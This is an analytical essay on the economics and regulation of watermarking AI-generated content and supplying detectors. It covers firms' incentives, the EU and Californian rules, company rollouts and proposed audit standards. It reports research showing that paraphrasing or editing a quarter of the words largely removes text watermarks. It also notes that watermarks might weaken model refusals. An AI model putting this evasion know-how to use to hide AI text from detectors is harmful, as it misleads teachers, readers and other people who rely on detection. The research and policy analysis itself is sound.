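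In the EU, Article 8 of the DSA may prevent lawmakers from requiring platforms to check uploads for marks. Reading a mark in a file is less intrusive than judging whether the file is lawful, but it still means examining every upload, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether that counts as general monitoring. The Commission can avoid the question for the largest platforms by treating checks for marks as one way to reduce the systemic risks that the DSA already obliges them to address. Smaller platforms could check voluntarily, and would be more likely to do so if AI developers gave them a single free detector for all their marks.

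## How a detection duty changes what firms invest in

Two firms sell similar AI systems and each earn 100 a year. Marking outputs and running a detector would cost either firm 2. Some customers dislike marks, so if only one firm marks its outputs, it also loses 10 in revenue to the other.

| | Firm B does not mark | Firm B marks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A does not mark | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 110, B earns 88 |
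| Firm A marks | A earns 88, B earns 110 | A earns 98, B earns 98 |

A and B each earn 12 more by not marking, whatever the other does. They would not choose marking even if they could sign a binding agreement, because they earn 98 each if both mark and 100 each if neither does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player also gains by not cooperating but both would be better off if both cooperated. The benefit of marking goes to teachers, newspaper readers and other outsiders, who have no part in the agreement.

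A law that makes both firms mark their outputs costs them 4 in total. It is worthwhile if outsiders gain more than 4, after subtracting the losses of customers who preferred unmarked outputs. It also has to be enforced, because a firm that ignores the law while its rival complies still gains 12. If the 100 is a large firm's worldwide turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would take back only 3 of that 12. Daily penalties for defying an order could make up the difference.

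Some customers may switch to an open-weight model that they can run at home without marks. If each firm loses 5 in revenue this way once both mark, each earns 93. Outsiders also gain less, because the customers who left now produce unmarked content. Those customers brought in only a twentieth of the firms' original revenue, but because they left to avoid marks, they probably include an unusually large share of the people who want to deceive someone.

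The 10 a firm gains by dropping its mark matters more than the 2 that marking costs. If marking cost nothing, each firm would earn 100 whether both marked or neither did, so they would have little reason to oppose a law requiring marks. But each would still gain 10 by secretly dropping its mark while the other kept marking.

### When a firm pays only for the harm it knows about

A detector can also be expensive because it changes what a firm knows. Suppose a firm's system produces 20 harmful outputs a year, each costing 1 unit in liability. The firm knows of 2 of them and would know of 12 with a better detector.

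| What the firm pays for | Bill with 2 known cases | Bill with 12 known cases | Effect of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cases it knows of | 2 | 12 | Costs the firm 10 |
| All cases, where finding one halves its harm | 19 | 14 | Saves the firm 5 |

Without the detector, the firm in the second row pays 1 for the two known cases and 18 for the rest. With it, the firm pays 6 for the twelve known cases and 8 for the rest. If finding a case also halved its harm in the first row, the detector would still raise that firm's bill from 1 to 6. Victims suffer 5 less harm either way, but a firm that pays only for known cases loses money by using the detector.

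Existing law has elements of both rules. In negligence cases, courts consider what a firm should have known, so a firm gains less by staying ignorant. But California's procedure for licensees who remove marks and the American duty to report child abuse images both depend on actual knowledge, which gives firms a reason not to look.

A duty to supply outsiders with a detector makes it harder for a firm to stay deliberately ignorant, because a journalist or a victim's lawyer can find a case and tell the firm. But if the firm pays only for known cases, it also has a reason to restrict access to the detector or make it less sensitive. Lawmakers could instead charge firms for all harm except the cases they find and deal with promptly. The bill would then fall from 18 to 8, a stronger incentive than in the table, but the victims of the twelve known cases would get nothing from the firm. No study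 appears to have measured how any of these rules affects spending on detectors, so the example is a prediction.

### The text watermark that OpenAI did not release

The evidence for the first example is better. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls devising a text watermark at OpenAI in autumn 2022, which his colleague Hendrik Kirchner then built and tested. The company's leaders decided against using it, mainly because they feared customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor without one. Aaronson hoped California would solve this problem by requiring every firm to watermark, but the state's law left out text.

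The programmer Willison (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT users were warier. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less, and 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. We would expect this difference from the example, since the public gets most of the benefit and customers bear most of the burden.

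The 30% figure describes what people said they would do, and "less" could mean asking one fewer question a week or almost stopping. If each of those users had cut their spending by a third, OpenAI would have lost about 10% of its revenue from users, the same as in the example. Willison added that a watermark would not stop determined cheats, who could use another company's model.

OpenAI also had a less commercial concern, that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers. A reader of Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* (2024) welcomed that prospect, arguing that such tools are useless to any writer. The company may have been sincere about both concerns, so its decision doesn't prove that revenue was its only reason.

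### Text since the EU rule

Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024, before any law required it to. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a Google test with a sample of 20 million that found no difference in users' feedback between marked and unmarked text. The test measured whether people liked the answers, not whether they would leave if they learned that others could detect the text.

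Most outsiders could not detect Google's text watermark. Aaronson writes that Google heavily restricted access to its detector, which made the watermark of little use to academics who wanted to check students' work. Mowshowitz credits Google with a public detector, but Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, also found that detection for Google's deployed models requires information available only by application. Google's experience therefore fits the idea that customers object to detection more than to the mark, and a firm may lose little by marking text that few people can check.

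Anthropic attributes its watermark to the EU's AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the marks to one region. The method is a version of Google's, produces no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. The cost of 2 in the example is therefore probably too high for marking alone, although running a detector and handling complaints about it add more.

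The August announcement provoked the kind of reaction that OpenAI's leaders had feared. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions, but gives no number. Mowshowitz quotes one user who was drawn to open models because she did not want a company to alter outputs for any purpose except her own. He attributes most of the anger to dislike of Anthropic and to the mistaken belief that a watermark must make writing worse. He notes that Google and OpenAI attracted much less criticism, even though Google had started two years earlier. These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have published figures on how many customers left or where they went.

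Anthropic also marks more than the Act requires. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to register. The company also marks translations, which the European Commission's guidelines exempt. This is simpler for Anthropic but may burden customers with a legitimate exemption.

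OpenAI followed in October. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU, while businesses that build on its models could opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased approach in which researchers get the detector first.

Because of these choices, an American who dislikes watermarks can avoid them by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, but a customer in Paris cannot. The EU rule therefore removes the disadvantage of marking in the EU but not elsewhere, where Anthropic has accepted it, at least for now. Comparing how many customers each company lost in Europe and in the US after August would be a good test of this example, but only the companies have the data.

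Firms have been quicker to mark text than to let people check for the marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now watermark text, though six may not do so reliably when a developer changes certain settings. Anyone can check files for Claude's signed metadata, but the text detector is still in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and some other organisations. On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large AI companies were still struggling to let people check text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

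A firm may restrict access to its detector in good faith, since the EU code permits this for text and a public detector can weaken a mark. But the restriction also suits a firm worried about losing customers, so its conduct does not show which reason matters more.

### Images before and after the deadline

Firms were more willing to mark images voluntarily. OpenAI began adding metadata to DALL·E 3 images before any of these duties applied. Massin describes SynthID's spread to OpenAI and Google's other partners as part of an effort to get the whole industry using compatible watermarks. A firm that adopts an existing watermark avoids the cost of developing one, and each new partner makes a shared detector more useful. Customers probably also care less about marks in pictures, because someone who makes a birthday card loses nothing if a stranger can tell it is synthetic, while a pupil may lose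 a great deal if a teacher can tell that an essay is.

Even so, voluntary marking was far from universal. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's duty applied. They judged that 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking and only four (8%) adequately labelled deepfakes. They counted a label only if it was visible in the image itself, which is stricter than the European Commission's reading of the provider's duty.

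Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that some firms have more reason than others to mark AI-generated pictures. Many providers want to offer customers pictures without any sign of AI. But a company that trains its own models wants to keep synthetic images out of its training data, and one that owns a social network may face liability under EU law for what spreads there. Neither reason applies much to a small app company that uses someone else's model.

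The best evidence of how firms have behaved since the rules took effect comes from an August 2026 investigation by Indicator and WITNESS, which involved 243 tests. They looked for detectors at 13 companies that were then large enough for California's law to cover, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and specialists in images, voices, music and video avatars. Seven companies had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own company's generator.

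Gonzalez repeated the findings for the trade publication Compliance Week as a warning to companies about legal risk. If a firm offers no tool, users cannot check anything. The missed images are harder to interpret, because recognising every image is a demanding standard. If each of the six detectors had faced an equal share of the 243 tests, or about 40, one that recognised 98% of its firm's images would have had a 55% chance of missing at least one. The five detectors that missed images could therefore have been almost good enough or nearly useless.

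At the time of the August test, the EU's duty did not yet apply to older systems, and the Californian law had only just taken effect. California has since allowed firms to rely on another company's detector if it can read their marks, so some of the seven firms may no longer need their own. Nobody appears to have repeated the test since 2 December, when the EU's duty began to cover older systems. Until someone does, it is impossible to tell whether firms were slow to start or firmly unwilling to comply. The results also cannot be compared with those for the 50 generators, because that study looked for marks, not detectors, and covered different companies.

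### Moving to unmarked systems

The open-weight substitute in the example took 5 from each firm, but no study appears to have measured the real figure. People can also sometimes keep using a marked product and avoid its marks by paraphrasing its text with another model.

Nemecek and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes a watermark, using 250 passages that carried Google's text watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 82% of the original passages. After an open model paraphrased them without adding its own watermark, the detector found Google's in about 7%. When the paraphrasing model did add a watermark, a matching detector found the new one in 43% of the passages. If users paraphrased text this way, the firm whose model wrote the original would keep its revenue, but outsiders would lose most of the benefit of the watermark. Falling sales at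 firms that watermark their outputs would therefore understate how much people avoid watermarks.

Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. They can mark the models' outputs, even though someone running the same models at home can leave the marks out. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that offer the same open model, each with its own watermark key. Someone who finds a suspicious post might then have to check it with a hundred detectors.

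False alarms would make this worse. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would flag a given human-written text would be 63%. Even at 0.1%, the chance would be almost 10%. Each company could comply and still do very little to help anyone recognise AI text. Puccetti found that no method of marking text can work across firms without an agreement between providers and regulators. A firm therefore gets less from spending on its own detector than it would if its competitors had agreed on a common system.

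### Compliance for show

Nemecek and colleagues argue that watermarking rules without measurable standards encourage symbolic compliance. A company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, while providing a durable watermark with an open detector exposes the company to attacks, costs and lost customers. Uncertainty about future law gives companies another reason to do the minimum.

Suppose that, in the two-firm example, the law makes both firms mark their outputs but does not measure how durable the marks are. A durable mark costs 2 and drives away 10 of revenue, as before, while a mark that disappears after light editing costs 1 and drives away 2. A firm that uses the weak mark while its rival uses the durable one gains a net 8 from the rival and earns 107, instead of the 98 it would earn with a durable mark. The law stops firms from competing by leaving out marks, but they now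 compete by weakening them.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector recognises about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. That falls to 17% if someone changes a quarter of the words. Neither the EU's Act nor its code specifies whether this is good enough, which leaves room for companies that only want to look compliant. OpenAI deserves some credit for making the weakness public, since such a company would have had little reason to do so.

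Nemecek and colleagues would require a detection rate of at least 90% after common changes, and a false positive rate of at most 1%, for systems used in sensitive areas such as elections and education. The most critical uses would need 95% and 0.1%. In their tests of 500 marked outputs per method, the image and video watermarks met the 90% standard after ordinary changes such as compression, but the text and audio watermarks fell well short.

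Nemecek and colleagues also want accredited outsiders to do the testing, because a company can design a product to pass a known test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years, until independent researchers measured their emissions on the road. Independent laboratories already test cryptographic products for the US government, and the manufacturers pay. Under the proposal, every provider would submit its watermarking method to a publicly funded set of tests, and whoever used a system in a sensitive area would pay for the full audit. They expect standards bodies to need about a year to agree on the tests, and enforcement in sensitive areas to take two to four years.

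One weakness of this proposal is its single 90% standard for every kind of content. OpenAI's text watermark would miss that standard on 200-token passages, even unedited ones. A regulator that enforced the standard would have to keep most text generators out of schools or admit that it was not technically feasible. It would be more practical to set a lower standard for text, publish every firm's results, and raise the standard as methods improve. Publication alone would discourage weak watermarks, because newspapers and schools could see which companies' detectors were worth using.

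Critics worry that watermarks give false confidence and distract from other ways of dealing with deception. Nemecek and colleagues blame this on unaudited watermarks and would make firms disclose how their marks fail. But even perfect independent audits would not fully solve these problems, because firms that ignored the rule would still produce unmarked content, which people could mistake for genuine content.

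### Effects on other safety work

Supporters of a detection duty could hope that it would also lead firms to invest in better monitoring of misuse. Suppose a bank gave an AI firm 10,000 fraudulent emails, and the firm's detector found its watermark in 600. The firm would learn that fraudsters were using its system on a significant scale, and could look for similar requests in its usage records. Anthropic's watermark does not identify customers, so its detector could only start such an investigation. There appears to be no published case of a text watermark helping a firm in this way.

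Misuse monitoring also has a separate legal basis in the EU. Uuk reports that in July the EU's AI Office explained to signatories of the code for general-purpose models how analysing the way people use a model can form part of monitoring after release. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that a draft of that code mentioned watermarks and fingerprints as ways to monitor serious risks and trace incidents. A firm could therefore use one system for both detection and misuse monitoring. But analysing requests reveals more about misuse than finding marks in the content that happens to reach a detector, so a government that mainly wanted better monitoring would do better to require monitoring itself.

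The opposite concern is that detection takes engineers away from work on graver risks, such as models that help people make weapons or that escape human control. No AI company appears to have published how many people work on marking and detection, or whether they came from other safety teams. The little evidence available suggests that the basic technology needs few people, since Aaronson designed OpenAI's watermark and one colleague built and tested it. Adding marks to 19 models, vetting applicants for a detector and protecting the keys all take more work. This work displaces other safety work if a company's safety budget is fixed, but it may displace nothing if the company treats it as a legal cost, like tax advice.

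Research reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) suggests that watermarks can also change how a model behaves and make it less secure. This is plausible for watermarks that favour certain words, because a slight preference could occasionally turn a refusal into a compliant answer. A watermark that leaves each word's probability unchanged on average should leave the average refusal rate unchanged. Firms can check for such changes by giving a model the same harmful requests with and without the watermark. The tests of user feedback that Google and Anthropic cite do not measure this, since a person who gets a dangerous answer may be satisfied with it.

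The forum post *Watermarking considered overrated?* suggests that a company might have to protect a watermark by withholding information about its model that safety researchers could use, so fewer people could do some kinds of research. The post also suggests a possible solution: building the watermark into the model's weights. Alternatively, a company could give trusted researchers access to an unmarked version. The concern seems reasonable for firms that would otherwise publish such information, but it is still conjecture.

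### Large firms and small ones

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A detection service that costs $500,000 a year would take 5% of revenue at a company that earns $10 million and 0.005% at one that earns $10 billion. Nemecek and colleagues accept that their proposal would slow smaller firms and open-source developers, and suggest lower fees and public funding to reduce the effect. They also note that Google's text watermark is now available in a widely used open-source library, which makes marking cheap for open models. Audits and detectors are therefore more likely than marking to burden small firms.

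Google and Meta do not publicly present the rules as an advantage. Massin worries that more regulation could harm Europe's competitiveness, and Reinisch, in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warns of added complexity for providers and too many labels for users. These concerns are only weak evidence that large firms did not seek the rules to keep out competitors, because companies often complain about regulation that hurts their rivals more.

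Uneven enforcement could instead favour small firms. If regulators and journalists examine only the best-known companies, a little-known company can ignore the duty and attract customers who dislike marks, as the unmarked rival does in the example. The August test covered only large services, so it provides no evidence on whether this happens. More laws will increase the pressure on firms that operate in many places. Gonzalez reports that Washington's requirements are due to start in January and that Oregon and New York are expected to follow. As such rules spread, it becomes simpler for a large firm to mark everything everywhere, while a small firm may choose to stay out of some markets.

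Shared technology gives its owner a different kind of advantage. A small company that adopts SynthID gets a well-tested image watermark without developing one, but depends on Google, a much larger competitor, to keep the detector running. Google could later raise the price or limit access. There is no sign that it has, and its partners include companies powerful enough to object. A small firm would still be safer with a detector run by an independent body.
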